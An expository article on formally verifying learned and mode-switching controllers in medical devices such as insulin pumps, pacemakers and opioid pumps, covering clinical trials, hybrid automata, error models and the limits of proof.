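# Formal verification of learned controllers in medical devices that switch between operating modes

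## Medical devices with learned controllers, and what a safety proof would claim

Closed-loop medical devices repeatedly measure the body, compute an action and carry it out without a person approving each step. A pacemaker does this to control the heartbeat, and an insulin pump linked to a glucose sensor does it to control blood sugar. The controller is the part that computes the action, and the plant is what it acts on, here the patient's body together with the sensor and the actuator. In most closed-loop devices, people wrote the controller's rules or derived them from equations. A few devices, mostly experimental, use a learned controller, whose rule comes from data. A training program adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs match a large set of examples or score well on a stated goal.

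Formal verification means proving mathematically that every behaviour of a model meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what must always or never happen. Engineers have long applied it to computer chips and railway signalling. Learned controllers in medical devices are harder to verify. A trained network is one long formula with thousands or millions of weights, none of which has a clinical meaning, so nobody can check it by reading it. The devices also switch between modes, each with its own fixed set of rules or equations. An insulin pump, for example, may have different modes for a meal, a run and a night's sleep. Most of the published work on proving these devices safe concerns automated insulin delivery.

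### How automated insulin delivery works

In type 1 diabetes, the body has destroyed the pancreatic cells that make insulin, the hormone many tissues need to take up glucose from the blood. Patients must take insulin in doses that keep their glucose within a fairly narrow band, which Kushner, Bequette and colleagues put at 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) in *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems*. Glucose below this band is called hypoglycaemia and can lead to loss of consciousness, seizures, coma or death. Glucose above it is called hyperglycaemia and damages the heart, kidneys, eyes and nerves over the long term. Too much insulin is more dangerous than too little because it causes harm faster, so the lower limit matters most in a safety specification.

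In an automated insulin system, a continuous glucose monitor takes readings under the skin, an algorithm on the pump or a phone computes a dose, and the pump infuses it under the skin. Basal insulin is the slow background supply that balances the glucose the liver releases all day. A bolus is a larger dose given all at once to cover a meal or correct a high reading.

The difficulty is mostly timing. Infused insulin has to diffuse into the blood before it acts. According to Kushner and colleagues, it reaches peak action after about 75 minutes and stays in the body for three to five hours. The pump cannot remove insulin it has already infused. They compare the task to cruise control in a car with no brakes and an accelerator that responds late and then sticks. Glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose, was not available in a shelf-stable form for pumps when they wrote, so the device could only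 respond to low glucose by stopping the infusion and letting the liver bring glucose back up.

Insulin acts slowly, so a controller that ignores earlier doses can give too much. Suppose one unit eventually lowers a certain person's glucose by 50 mg/dL. At a reading of 200, the controller gives 1.8 units, enough to bring the level down to 110. Half an hour later the reading has barely changed. A controller that ignored the first dose would give another 1.8 units, which would send glucose toward 20. Real controllers avoid this by keeping a running estimate of the insulin that has yet to act. The state used in a safety proof must also include this pending insulin, which no sensor measures, because a person at 120 mg/dL is safe with no insulin pending but may be an hour or two from an emergency with four units pending.

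Meals and exercise make glucose even harder to control. Carbohydrate from some meals can reach the blood as late as five hours after eating, and physical activity can lower glucose long after it ends. *Closed-loop therapy*, a 2025 review, lists six clinically approved systems. All are "hybrid", meaning that they adjust insulin automatically every five to ten minutes but still need the user to announce meals, because no sensor directly detects that a meal is coming. One of the six, the iLet, does not require users to count carbohydrates, but they must still announce meals.

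### Which devices have learned controllers

Several other devices close the loop in the same sense. A conventional pacemaker waits a set interval for a natural heartbeat and delivers a pulse if none comes, which requires timers and thresholds but no learning. The adaptive brain stimulators on the market for Parkinson's disease raise or lower their current when the strength of a brain rhythm crosses thresholds that a clinician sets. Ventilators with automatic modes use rules and physiological equations to adjust pressure, rate or oxygen. Research on learned ventilator control has mostly been limited to hospital records, simulators and artificial test lungs.

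Learning has gone further in devices that move limbs. Some commercial prosthetic arms use a classifier, trained on the wearer's own muscle signals, to identify the intended grip or movement. Research groups have built exoskeletons in which a neural network either computes the assisting torque or estimates the inputs to a simpler rule that does. An exoskeleton error can cause a stumble or fall within a fraction of a second, whereas an insulin error takes an hour to show.

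According to *Closed-loop therapy*, approved insulin delivery systems usually use one of three conventional types of algorithm. Proportional-integral-derivative control computes the dose from the current gap between measured and target glucose, the accumulated past gap, and the gap's rate of change. Fuzzy logic turns expert rules of thumb into graded responses. Model predictive control uses equations for the patient's metabolism to forecast glucose under different doses, and picks the best dose.

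Product names do not reliably show whether a device uses a learned controller. Medtrum (2026), a Shanghai manufacturer, calls the algorithm in its TouchCare system "self-learning". Beta Bionics (2026), which makes the iLet, submitted an algorithm named 3D Intelligence to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Beta Bionics' 3D Intelligence Algorithm Wins FDA Clearance* (RTTNews, 2026) reports that the agency cleared it in December. Neither label shows that the algorithm is a neural network, because a conventional controller can adapt too. It can, for example, update its estimate of how much insulin a person needs in a day, and an engineer can write down what such an update does. MiniMed (2026) sells a system that makes corrections every five minutes and can add insulin when the user has missed or underestimated a meal dose, but the company still describes its fully closed-loop technology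 as investigational.

The research literature describes many more learned components than learned controllers. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviews 69 studies of algorithms for handling unannounced meals, some based on machine learning and others on simple thresholds or control theory. The median study detected 88 per cent of meals, and typical detection times ranged from 25 to 40 minutes, but a substantial part of the evidence came from simulation alone. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial of a neural network that detects meals and doses for them alongside a model predictive controller. The network detected 83.3 per cent of meals, after 25.9 minutes on average. However, 16.6 per cent of its detections were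 false, and a false detection can lead the system to give insulin for a meal the patient did not eat.

Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomized trials up to July 2026 and found seven. Four tested systems that advise a patient or a doctor, who may refuse the advice. In one of these, users accepted 78.7 per cent of the recommended meal doses. A closed-loop device acts without this approval. Of the three closed-loop trials, one kept a conventional predictive controller and added a neural network that forecasts low glucose and suspends the pump. This reverses the more familiar arrangement, in which a simple program supervises a learned one. In the other two trials, both from the University of Virginia, the neural network was itself the controller.

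### The University of Virginia trials

The Virginia group already had a good model predictive controller. At every step it has to solve an optimization problem by repeated numerical approximation, which is demanding for the small processor in a pump. Boris Kovatchev and colleagues ran this controller through about 4.5 million simulated days of varied physiology and behaviour, recorded what it did, and trained a neural network to give the same doses. The network computes each dose from its inputs by a fixed sequence of matrix multiplications, so it needs no solver.

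Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes then spent 20 hours in a hotel under each controller, in random order, keeping to their daily routines as closely as they could, as the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes. The trial was open-label, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, so participants and staff knew which controller was running. Rodrigues and colleagues give the results in detail:

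| Measure | Neural network | Original controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL | 86.08% | 87.25% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.88% | 1.79% |
| Mean glucose | 130.0 mg/dL | 132.3 mg/dL |
| Computing time per dose | 1.4 ms | 8.3 ms |

After statistical adjustment, time in range differed by 0.63 percentage points, and no adverse events occurred. The researchers also ran both algorithms in the background on identical inputs and compared the doses, which differed by only 0.031 units per hour on average.

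This is good evidence that the network copies the original controller well under ordinary conditions, but weak evidence about rare dangers. The trial lacked the statistical power to establish even that the network is no worse than the original. Fifteen people for 20 hours makes 300 hours of network control, or about 3,600 doses at one every five minutes. No adverse events occurred, but a trial of 15 people would usually have none even if the true rate were one in a hundred, and the usual 95 per cent bound excludes only rates above about 18 per cent. In the dose comparison, the average difference of 0.031 units per hour does not limit the size of the largest single disagreement. One very wrong dose in ten thousand could harm a patient without noticeably changing that average.

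According to Rodrigues and colleagues, Kovatchev's group acknowledged the "black-box" problem and called for rigorous training procedures, regulatory oversight and safety supervision from outside the network. Modular designs for the artificial pancreas had such supervision before neural networks were introduced. In these designs, a separate module predicts hypoglycaemia and reduces the dose that the main controller requests. When such a supervisor is active, the glucose results depend on both the network and the supervisor, so they are weak evidence of what the network would have done alone.

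The network also stayed fixed throughout the trial. In an interview for Consultant360's *Adding AI Technology to Artificial Pancreas Improves Device Efficiency*, Kovatchev said that the first study tested only whether a network could handle the task, and that the next aim was a network that learns from the person wearing it. This difference matters greatly for verification, because a theorem proved about a fixed network stays true of that network but doesn't cover the new one that results when learning changes the weights.

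The second trial tested a much smaller network in AIDANET, a system designed to run without meal announcements. Pryor and colleagues reported it in *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025). The network takes up 11 kilobytes, while the previous version took up roughly 3,500. BiotechHunter's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET* explains that a separate module detects meals from their effects and gives a quick priming dose. Six adults spent a week on their usual care and a week on AIDANET while living normally. Time in range was 63.3 per cent on usual care and 66.4 per cent on AIDANET, and time below 70 mg/dL was 0.9 and 1.6 per cent. Both differences are weak evidence because the trial had only six participants and the standard deviations were larger than the differences.

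During the AIDANET week, participants also tried two ways of announcing meals, for one day each. Time in range was 57.1 per cent with full carbohydrate counting and 70.5 per cent with a simplified "easy bolus". It seems unlikely that giving the device more information made control worse, and the investigators suggested cautious insulin settings and uncontrolled diets as possible reasons for the difference. Each way of announcing meals is a mode that the user sets, and the trial observed each for six person-days.

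Pryor's group also checked the small network against the original algorithm. In a retrospective analysis, 99 per cent of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of the original's, and the two did not differ at all when glucose was below 70. These results are more useful than an average because they describe most of the distribution and report the dangerous region separately. But at a dose every five minutes, the remaining one per cent is about three doses a day, and the published percentile does not limit how large those differences may be. Proving a limit for all inputs requires verifying the network itself.

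Larger trials are under way. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Fully Closed Loop At Home (FCL@Home)* describes a three-site study of AIDANET planned for 36 people aged 14 to 60. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Randomized Parallel Clinical Trial of AIDANET* describes a comparison between usual care and the system, used with and without meal announcements in four-week phases. Two more trials concern the priming module. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* describes one planned for 16 adults, for which the investigators trained the module by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. AI Analytics' *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming* describes a follow-up with a planned enrolment of 50, which was due to run from May 2026 to April 2027. None of the four is among the seven trials that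 Rodrigues and colleagues found.

A network that imitates a trusted controller can be verified by checking how far it ever departs from the original. The reinforcement-learning module was trained on reward and has no original to compare with, so it can only be checked against a specification of what must not happen to the patient.

### Testing, falsification, verification and certification

People use the word "verified" loosely for several kinds of evidence, and it helps to have one specification in view while telling them apart. Write G(t) for the patient's glucose at time t. Let X be a set of starting conditions, including pending insulin, and let D be a set of possible disturbances: meals, exercise, sensor errors. A simple specification is then:

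for every x in X, every d in D and every t from 0 to 24 hours, G(t) ≥ 70 mg/dL.

Real specifications are subtler, since brief dips a little below 70 are common and usually harmless. The hard word in this one is "every".

Testing means running the device on chosen cases and looking at the results. A clinical trial tests the device on people, so it requires no assumptions about how insulin works. However, it covers only the starting conditions and disturbances that happened to occur during the trial.

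A simulation trial replaces the patient with a set of equations. Research on insulin controllers relies heavily on the UVA/Padova simulator, a population of virtual patients that the FDA accepts for preclinical work. Simulation can cover millions of days and any number of dangerous situations at no risk to anyone, but it remains a finite sample. A controller that uses the last two hours of glucose readings, taken every five minutes, receives 24 numbers. Even with each reading sorted into only ten levels, there are 10^24 possible histories, while the 4.5 million simulated days behind the Virginia network contain about 1.3 billion five-minute steps. Sampling works as well as it does because most of those histories are physiologically impossible and neighbouring ones usually lead to similar doses, but neither fact guarantees how the controller will behave on histories that were not simulated.

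Falsification uses simulation to search for failures. For each simulated day, the program computes a margin, the lowest value of G(t) minus 70, and an optimization method then changes the meals, timings and sensor errors to lower the margin. A negative margin is a concrete failure that engineers can replay and repair. If the search stops with the smallest margin at plus 8, the controller may be safe or the search may have missed a failure, so the result does not prove that the controller is safe.

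Formal verification replaces individual runs with reasoning about whole sets of them. It might prove that the margin is at least 3 for every x in X and every d in D, including combinations that nobody simulated. No number of tests can support so strong a claim, but the claim covers only the model and the parts of the system included in the proof. *GlucOS* (2024) describes an automated insulin delivery system designed so that its most critical components can be proved correct while any predictive algorithm, including a deep neural network, runs alongside them. This is a sensible design, but it means that a system with formally verified parts may contain a network about which nobody has proved anything.

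Certification means that a regulator or an independent assessor has judged the evidence for a device's safety to be sufficient. The evidence may include trials, simulations, hazard analyses and records of how the manufacturer develops software. It may also include a proof, but FDA clearance of an insulin algorithm does not mean that one exists.

### From proof to safety

A theorem that a model's glucose never falls below 70 mg/dL is a claim about equations. Concluding that a person wearing a pump is safe requires an argument with four premises. If all four are true, the device will not cause the harm in question, but if any is false, the patient may be harmed even if the proof is correct.

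1. The specification captures the harm. Whatever the proof rules out must include the events that injure patients.
2. The model includes everything the real patient and device can do. That takes in all the modes and the changes between them, as well as delays, sensor errors and differences from one body to another.
3. The calculation covers every behaviour of the model, with no gaps between time steps, no omitted combinations and no rounding errors that could hide a violation.
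4. The deployed device is the one that the engineers verified, and it remains so through software updates, worn parts and any further learning.

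## Operating modes and the hybrid automaton

The second premise, that the model includes everything the real patient and device can do, is hard to satisfy when the system has several modes. The device sets some modes, but others are physiological states or activities of the patient, and the device detects them late, imperfectly or not at all.

### Where modes come from

An insulin pump may run in automatic, manual or suspended mode. Its software sets the mode, sometimes at the user's request, and stores it in memory, so the active mode is always known. In a hospital, a command to change modes can also arrive over a network, where it may get lost. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes one remedy, in which a supervising computer sends each device a list of modes instead of a single mode. A device that receives no new list works through the last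 one it received and ends in a fail-safe mode.

Physiological modes exist whether or not a device detects them. Glucose is low, in range or high, the heart is in a normal or abnormal rhythm, and a walking leg is in stance (on the ground) or in swing. The device infers the mode from a measurement. For glucose this takes one comparison, which is unreliable mainly near the boundary between modes. Identifying a heart rhythm takes longer, because a single early beat is weak evidence of an abnormal rhythm and a pacemaker has to count several before it responds.

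A walking exoskeleton's physical mode depends on which feet are on the ground, but *Feedback Control of an Exoskeleton for Paraplegics* (Harib, Hereid and colleagues, 2018) points out that a foot's landing is a clean event only in an ideal simulator. The paper's exoskeleton, Atalante, has force sensors under each foot. Its software uses the measured vertical force and the time elapsed in the step to decide when to exchange the roles of the two legs. The software's mode can therefore differ briefly from the physical mode at every step.

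Some modes correspond to what the user is doing, such as eating, exercising, sleeping or climbing stairs. An insulin pump has no direct sensor for any of these activities, so either the user announces the mode or software infers it from its effects. Users forget to announce it, and inference is slow.

A model needs one variable for the device's mode and another for the patient's physical state. If a patient goes for a run without telling the pump, the pump stays in its ordinary mode while the body is exercising. A model with a single "exercise" switch for both cannot represent this case, so a proof about the model would not cover it.

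### The parts of a hybrid automaton

A hybrid automaton combines smooth change, which differential equations describe, with sudden changes of mode. In the definition that Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, use, it consists of:

- a finite set Q of modes;
- a list x of continuous variables, such as glucose and pending insulin, with a set of permitted starting states;
- for each mode q, a flow dx/dt = f_q(x, u), the differential equation that applies in that mode, where u is the input from outside;
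- for each mode, a mode invariant, the set of values of x for which the system may remain in the mode;
- for each permitted change from q to q′, a guard, the set of values of x for which the change may happen;
- for each change, a reset, a rule for the values of x immediately afterwards.

A behaviour is a sequence of smooth segments joined by jumps. Each segment obeys the flow and the mode invariant of its mode and ends at a point where some guard holds. The guard only permits the jump. What forces it is the mode invariant, because the system has to leave when staying would violate it. (In verification, "invariant" on its own usually means something stronger, a condition that stays true for ever once it is true. A mode invariant only has to hold while the mode lasts.)

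In *Continuous-time Models for System Design and Analysis*, for example, Alur, Giacobbe and colleagues model a heart muscle cell with two voltages, whose difference is the voltage across the cell membrane, and four modes: resting, stimulus, upstroke and repolarization. At rest the membrane voltage is low. An electrical pulse from a neighbouring cell moves the cell into the stimulus mode, where the voltage climbs. The invariant of this mode allows the voltage to rise only to a threshold V_T, where the guard for the upstroke mode is enabled, so a cell that reaches V_T must fire. If the pulse ends before then, the cell returns to rest. Each mode has two simple linear equations, which together replace a much more complicated nonlinear description.

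In the heart cell only the mode jumps, but in the exoskeleton the joint speeds jump too. They change when the swinging foot hits the ground, while the joint angles stay the same, because Harib and colleagues model the impact as instantaneous. The guard is contact with the ground, and the reset calculates the new speeds from the old ones.

A hybrid automaton is often nondeterministic, meaning that it allows more than one choice at the same moment. A guard may hold while the mode invariant still allows the system to stay in its current mode, or two guards may hold at once. Engineers use nondeterminism deliberately to model anything the designer does not control, such as when a person eats. The automaton allows every possibility, and a proof has to cover them all.

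### A controller with five insulin levels

*Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) presents a small insulin controller designed as a test problem for verification tools, not for use in a pump. The controller has no learned part, so all of its modes are explicit. It delivers insulin at one of five constant rates, from i0 (zero) to i4. Every five minutes it compares the sensor reading with one threshold for moving up a level and another for moving down.

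| Levels | Move up when the reading is at least | Move down when the reading is at most |
|---|---|---|
| i0 and i1 | 80 mg/dL | 75 mg/dL |
| i1 and i2 | 120 mg/dL | 115 mg/dL |
| i2 and i3 | 180 mg/dL | 175 mg/dL |
| i3 and i4 | 300 mg/dL | 295 mg/dL |

The 5 mg/dL gap between the two thresholds creates hysteresis, so the switching point depends on whether the reading is rising or falling. With a single threshold at 180, readings of 179, 181 and 179 would change the rate at each check. With two thresholds, the controller switches to the higher rate at 181 and keeps it until the reading falls to 175.

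Here is an invented evening, starting at level i2 soon after dinner:

| Minutes | Reading (mg/dL) | Level before | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 178 | i2 | i2 |
| 40 | 183 | i2 | i3 |
| 120 | 236 | i3 | i3 |
| 200 | 178 | i3 | i3 |
| 205 | 174 | i3 | i2 |
| 290 | 117 | i2 | i2 |
| 295 | 114 | i2 | i1 |
| 375 | 74 | i1 | i0 |
| 400 | 78 | i0 | i0 |
| 410 | 81 | i0 | i1 |

The reading of 178 occurs twice. The pump delivers i2 when readings are rising and i3 when they are falling. The reading alone does not determine the dose, because the dose also depends on the mode, which carries some information about earlier readings. A neural network that received only the current reading could not reproduce this controller, however long it was trained. It would also need the previous level or some earlier readings.

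The hybrid automaton needs one variable that the table lacks, a clock τ that counts the minutes since the last check. Its flow is dτ/dt = 1 in every mode. Each mode invariant is τ ≤ 5, each guard requires τ = 5 along with the threshold condition, and each jump resets τ to zero. Every mode also has a jump to itself, for checks at which the reading has crossed no threshold. The clock matters for safety because glucose can fall below 75 just after a check, and the pump will then keep delivering insulin for almost five minutes.

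Chen and colleagues allow the sensor reading to be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL in either direction at every check, with no pattern to the errors. The hysteresis is too narrow for errors this large. If the true value at the sensor stays at 118, the readings may alternate between 112 and 122, and the controller will then alternate between i1 and i2 all night. Only a gap of more than 20 mg/dL between the switching thresholds would rule this out. When the true value is between 170 and 190, a controller at i2 may stay there or move to i3, so a proof has to cover both cases.

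Such regular alternation is unlikely in a real sensor, whose errors at neighbouring moments resemble each other, so the error model is harsher than reality in this respect. It is also milder than reality, because a faulty or badly calibrated sensor can be wrong by much more than 10. Chen and colleagues leave faults out because, they argue, no algorithm can be expected to perform well when it cannot tell a faulty reading from an accurate one. That is a fair reason to limit the theorem, but something else then has to catch the faults.

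### The patient in the model

The flows come from Chiara Dalla Man and colleagues' model of the patient, which is used in the UVA/Padova simulator. It divides the body into compartments, each holding an amount of glucose or insulin, and gives the rates at which the contents move between them. The model has thirteen variables in *Learning Insulin-Glucose Dynamics in the Wild* (2020).

Three of these track the digestion of a meal. Carbohydrate enters the stomach as solid, becomes liquid, and passes into the gut, from which glucose enters the blood at a rate Ra. The stomach empties at a rate that depends on how full it is.

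Two more hold the glucose itself: Gp in the plasma and the tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly, and Gt in tissues that exchange it slowly. With the signs as Pompa, Panunzi and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison among three maximal mathematical models of the glucose-insulin system*, print them, the equations are:

dGp/dt = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k1·Gp + k2·Gt

dGt/dt = −Uid + k1·Gp − k2·Gt

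EGP is the glucose the liver releases, and E is the glucose the kidneys remove. Uii is the constant uptake by the brain and red blood cells, which doesn't need insulin, and Uid is the uptake that does. The k1 and k2 terms describe glucose moving between the two compartments, so each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. *Automatic and Structure-Aware Sparsification of Hybrid Neural ODEs* (2025) gives the same two equations.

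Insulin passes through four compartments: two under the skin, one in the plasma and one in the liver. If u is the pump's rate, the part under the skin is:

dIsc1/dt = −(kd + ka1)·Isc1 + u

dIsc2/dt = kd·Isc1 − ka2·Isc2

Insulin flows from the first compartment into both the second compartment and the blood, and from the second into the blood. Three more variables delay insulin's effect, one for uptake by the tissues and two in sequence for the liver. The thirteenth variable is the glucose under the skin, which lags behind blood glucose and is the only variable the sensor measures. The pending insulin that matters so much for safety is spread over several of the other twelve.

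All five modes of the controller's automaton share these equations and differ only in u, but the patient model also has modes. The kidneys remove no glucose until Gp passes a threshold, then remove it in proportion to the excess. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) added another mode change because insulin had been found to act more strongly as glucose falls into the hypoglycaemic range. This version increases tissue uptake once glucose is below the patient's basal level and holds the extra effect constant below 60 mg/dL. It also adds the body's own release of glucagon.

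Chen and colleagues use an older, simpler form without glucagon, and their equations omit loss through the kidneys. They also replace the three meal variables with a ready-made curve for glucose arriving from the gut, built from six quadratic pieces over twelve hours and scaled to the size of the meal. This leaves ten variables. They put the curve's error at about 0.03 per gram of carbohydrate and call the difference tiny, although by their own formula the curve peaks at only about 0.10 per gram. They do not prove that the original model stays within a stated distance of the simplified one. They argue that the original was fitted to imprecise laboratory measurements anyway. That seems reasonable for a test problem, but the resulting theorem applies only to the simplified model of the patient.

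Even copying these equations is error-prone. In the 2017 paper, the right-hand side for the first compartment under the skin is 0.0142·Isc1 − 0.0078·Isc2 + u. The first term should be negative, and the second does not belong there. As printed, the equation would make the amounts of insulin under the skin diverge after the pump stopped instead of decaying to zero. The coefficient 0.0142 is also suspect, because the neighbouring equations have fractions of 0.0152 and 0.0019 leaving this compartment every minute, a total of 0.0171. These are probably errors in the printed text, since the glucose ranges that the tool computed are plausible. Pompa and colleagues also had to correct two equations in the published description of the simulator's 2017 version. A proof can be valid even if the equation it uses was mistyped, so anyone relying on such a proof should check the file that the verification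 tool read.

### Adding an exercise mode

Chen and colleagues leave out exercise. Suppose an engineer adds a button that the user presses before a run to make the pump give less insulin for up to two hours. This changes every part of the automaton, although it looks like just one extra circle in the diagram.

The pump still needs to respond to glucose during the run, so the engineer has to copy all five levels with lower rates and probably different thresholds, which makes ten controller modes. People forget to press the button, or press it and then stay at home, so the user may or may not be exercising in each of these modes, which brings the automaton to twenty modes.

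Moving from i2 to i3 requires a high reading, but a user can press the button at any time and at any glucose level. The guard for the button press is therefore always enabled, and a proof has to allow for a press at the worst possible moment. A second clock measures the time since the press. It must be reset to zero on entry, and the mode needs an invariant that limits the clock to 120 minutes, which forces the return to normal delivery. The engineer must also specify which of the five ordinary levels follows the return.

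Resetting the pending insulin when the mode changes would be a serious mistake, because the change reduces only what the pump delivers from then on and does not affect the insulin already under the skin. A user who presses the button twenty minutes after a large bolus starts a run with nearly all of that insulin still to act.

The flows are the hardest part. Lowering u is easy, but the equations above have no term for how exercise changes the body's use of glucose. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the UVA/Padova simulator does not include physical activity, and instead uses the virtual patients from Resalat and colleagues' 2019 paper, *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. Those combine a different glucose model, Hovorka's, with separate equations for exercise, and draw on data from 20 real patients. An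 engineer who uses them has to replace the patient model as well as add a mode, and then redo every earlier proof.

A run also affects the body after it ends. In a model with only "exercising" and "not exercising" modes, the body would recover the moment the user sat down. A better model adds a continuous variable for the after-effect, which builds up during exercise and fades over the following hours, and uses the modes only to indicate whether the muscles are working now.

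### Four ways for a learned controller to depend on mode

In the five-level controller, a person chose the rates and thresholds. Training can supply different parts of such an automaton, and what needs to be verified depends on which parts are learned.

The simplest arrangement uses a separate network to compute the dose in each mode, such as one for the day and one for the night. Engineers can examine each network separately, but two networks that are each safe from their usual starting states may be unsafe in sequence. For example, if the night network's training examples all began with little pending insulin, a user who goes to bed straight after a large bolus starts it from a state that was absent from its training data.

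Alternatively, a single network receives the mode as an extra input, say 1 for exercise and 0 otherwise. For verification, this is almost the same as having two networks, because fixing that input at 0 or 1 leaves an ordinary network. But the modes share weights, so retraining on new examples of exercise can also change the doses during sleep, and the old proofs for sleep no longer apply.

In a third design, a learned classifier selects the mode, as in the prosthetic arms that identify the intended grip from muscle signals. The guard is then a product of training. The guard for "stairs", for example, is the set of sensor histories that the network assigns to stairs, which is harder to state and criticise than a threshold such as "reading at least 180". Even a classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time makes about twelve wrong decisions a minute if it decides twenty times a second. Designers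 usually require several decisions in a row to agree before the device changes mode, which removes many brief errors but delays every correct change.

The last possibility is a single network with no explicit modes, as in some exoskeletons. When Harib and colleagues wrote in 2018, the software of powered leg devices mostly stepped through phases such as stance, heel strike, toe-off and swing, with many settings to tune for each user. Some newer controllers do without labels for the phase or the activity. In one type, a network uses the last fraction of a second of joint angles and accelerations to estimate the torque that the wearer's muscles are producing. The motors then add a fixed share of that torque. In another, a network trained in simulation computes the motor torque directly. The same weights serve for walking, running and climbing stairs.

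This removes the risk that a classifier will misclassify stairs as level ground and cause the device to suddenly apply the wrong pattern of assistance. Between two activities, the estimate can change gradually, whereas a classifier has to output one label or the other.

The body and the world still have modes, however. Joint speeds still jump when a foot strikes the ground, so the plant model needs the same guards and resets as before. The specification also depends on the activity, because a torque that helps on stairs could throw a person who is standing still. To check whether the controller is safe on stairs, someone has to label the stairs, even if only in the test data. The researchers also chose which activities to include in the training data, and the software cannot report the ones they left out.

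The network itself can also have modes. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and otherwise output zero. Each pattern of on and off units makes the whole network a single linear formula, and the formula changes when a unit switches. These patterns are modes in the strict sense, with a fixed rule for each and a guard between them, but they have no names, and a network with 100 such units can have up to 2^100 of them. For networks built from smooth S-shaped functions instead, Ivanov and colleagues found a way to rewrite the whole network as a hybrid automaton. Each layer becomes a mode in which the units move to their new values according to a differential equation. A network with L layers of N units becomes an automaton with L + 1 modes and 2N variables, which a tool can then combine with the automaton of the plant.

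Controllers without mode labels are useful because neither the wearer nor the software has to name the mode. But they are harder to verify, because the engineer can no longer verify the modes one at a time.

### Pacemakers

A pacemaker is easier to model than an insulin pump because almost everything it does depends on timing. In *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues used a timed automaton, which is a hybrid automaton whose only continuous variables are clocks that all run at the same speed. Their pacemaker has leads in an atrium (an upper chamber of the heart) and a ventricle (a lower chamber), and its automaton is a set of five timers. One limits the time between ventricular beats to 1,000 milliseconds. Another delivers a ventricular pulse 150 milliseconds after an atrial beat if no natural ventricular beat has followed, and a third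 ensures that such pulses come at least 400 milliseconds after the previous ventricular beat. The other two make the device ignore signals that arrive too soon after a ventricular beat.

Jiang and colleagues modeled the heart as a generator that can produce a beat after any delay within a set range. When the range runs from zero to infinity, the generator covers every possible sequence of beats, including many that no heart produces. Alur and colleagues describe the heart in detail, as a chain of the four-mode cells. But tools handle timed automata much better than more general automata, so Alur and colleagues use a simpler model for the proof, one whose only continuous variables are clocks. They must then also prove that the simpler model can do everything the detailed one can.

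The pacemaker's ordinary mode, DDD, senses and paces both chambers. It is designed to follow every atrial beat with a ventricular one, so it drives the ventricles too fast when the atria beat abnormally fast. Pacemakers therefore switch to VDI, a mode that paces only the ventricle and does not follow the atria. In the version Jiang and colleagues modelled, a counter goes up for each interval between atrial beats shorter than about 350 milliseconds (170 beats a minute) and down for each longer one. When the counter reaches eight, the device waits another eight ventricular beats and then switches if the counter is still positive. The device returns to DDD when the counter falls to zero.

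Without mode switching, the pacemaker model met the requirements that ventricular beats never be more than 1,000 milliseconds apart and that a ventricular pulse never come too soon after a beat. Adding mode switching violated the 1,000-millisecond limit, though the other requirement still held. The limit failed because the device times the next ventricular pulse from the last ventricular beat in VDI but from the last atrial beat in DDD. If an atrial beat comes 900 milliseconds after the last ventricular beat and triggers the return to DDD, the pulse that was due at 1,000 milliseconds comes 150 milliseconds after the atrial beat, at 1,050. The delay can reach just under 1,150 milliseconds if the atrial beat comes just before the pulse was due.

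DDD passed on its own. The violation arose only in the change between modes, for atrial beats within one 150-millisecond window, so testing could easily miss it. One beat that is 150 milliseconds late will rarely hurt anyone, and the sensible repair may be to relax the requirement.

### Opioid pumps

After surgery, many patients control their own pain relief with a pump that gives a low background rate of an opioid and an extra dose when they press a button. Too much of the drug can stop their breathing. mLab's *physiological control systems* describes a system that adds a pulse oximeter, which measures heart rate and blood oxygen from outside the body, and a supervisor program that can order the pump to stop. Otherwise, the pump delivers the drug at the rate of its selected mode.

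The patient's button and the supervisor's order are both guards here, and the drug level in the body is the continuous variable. As with insulin, stopping the pump does not remove the drug already given. The supervisor also acts late, because the oximeter takes time to process its signal and the message takes time to reach the pump. A useful model has to include these delays because the drug level keeps rising during them.

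A detailed patient model is hard to search exhaustively. In *Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems*, Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues (2012) simulated a detailed model with continuous drug dynamics and used a model checker on a more abstract one. Their conclusion therefore depends on how well the two models correspond. *Utility of Statistical Model Checking of Stochastic Hybrid Automata* instead treats the patient's demand for the drug as random and uses statistical model checking, which runs the automaton many times to estimate how likely an event is. The estimate is useful for comparing pump settings but does not show that an overdose is impossible.

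### What no algorithm can decide

Determining whether a hybrid automaton can reach a forbidden state is an undecidable problem, meaning that no program can finish and give the correct answer for every automaton and every set of forbidden states.

Hybrid automata can imitate computers. Modes can represent the lines of a program, and a continuous variable can store a whole number n as 1/2^n, so that halving the variable adds one to n and doubling it subtracts one. For any computer program, we can therefore build an automaton that reaches its forbidden state exactly when the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will stop, so no general method can tell whether a hybrid automaton will reach its forbidden state.

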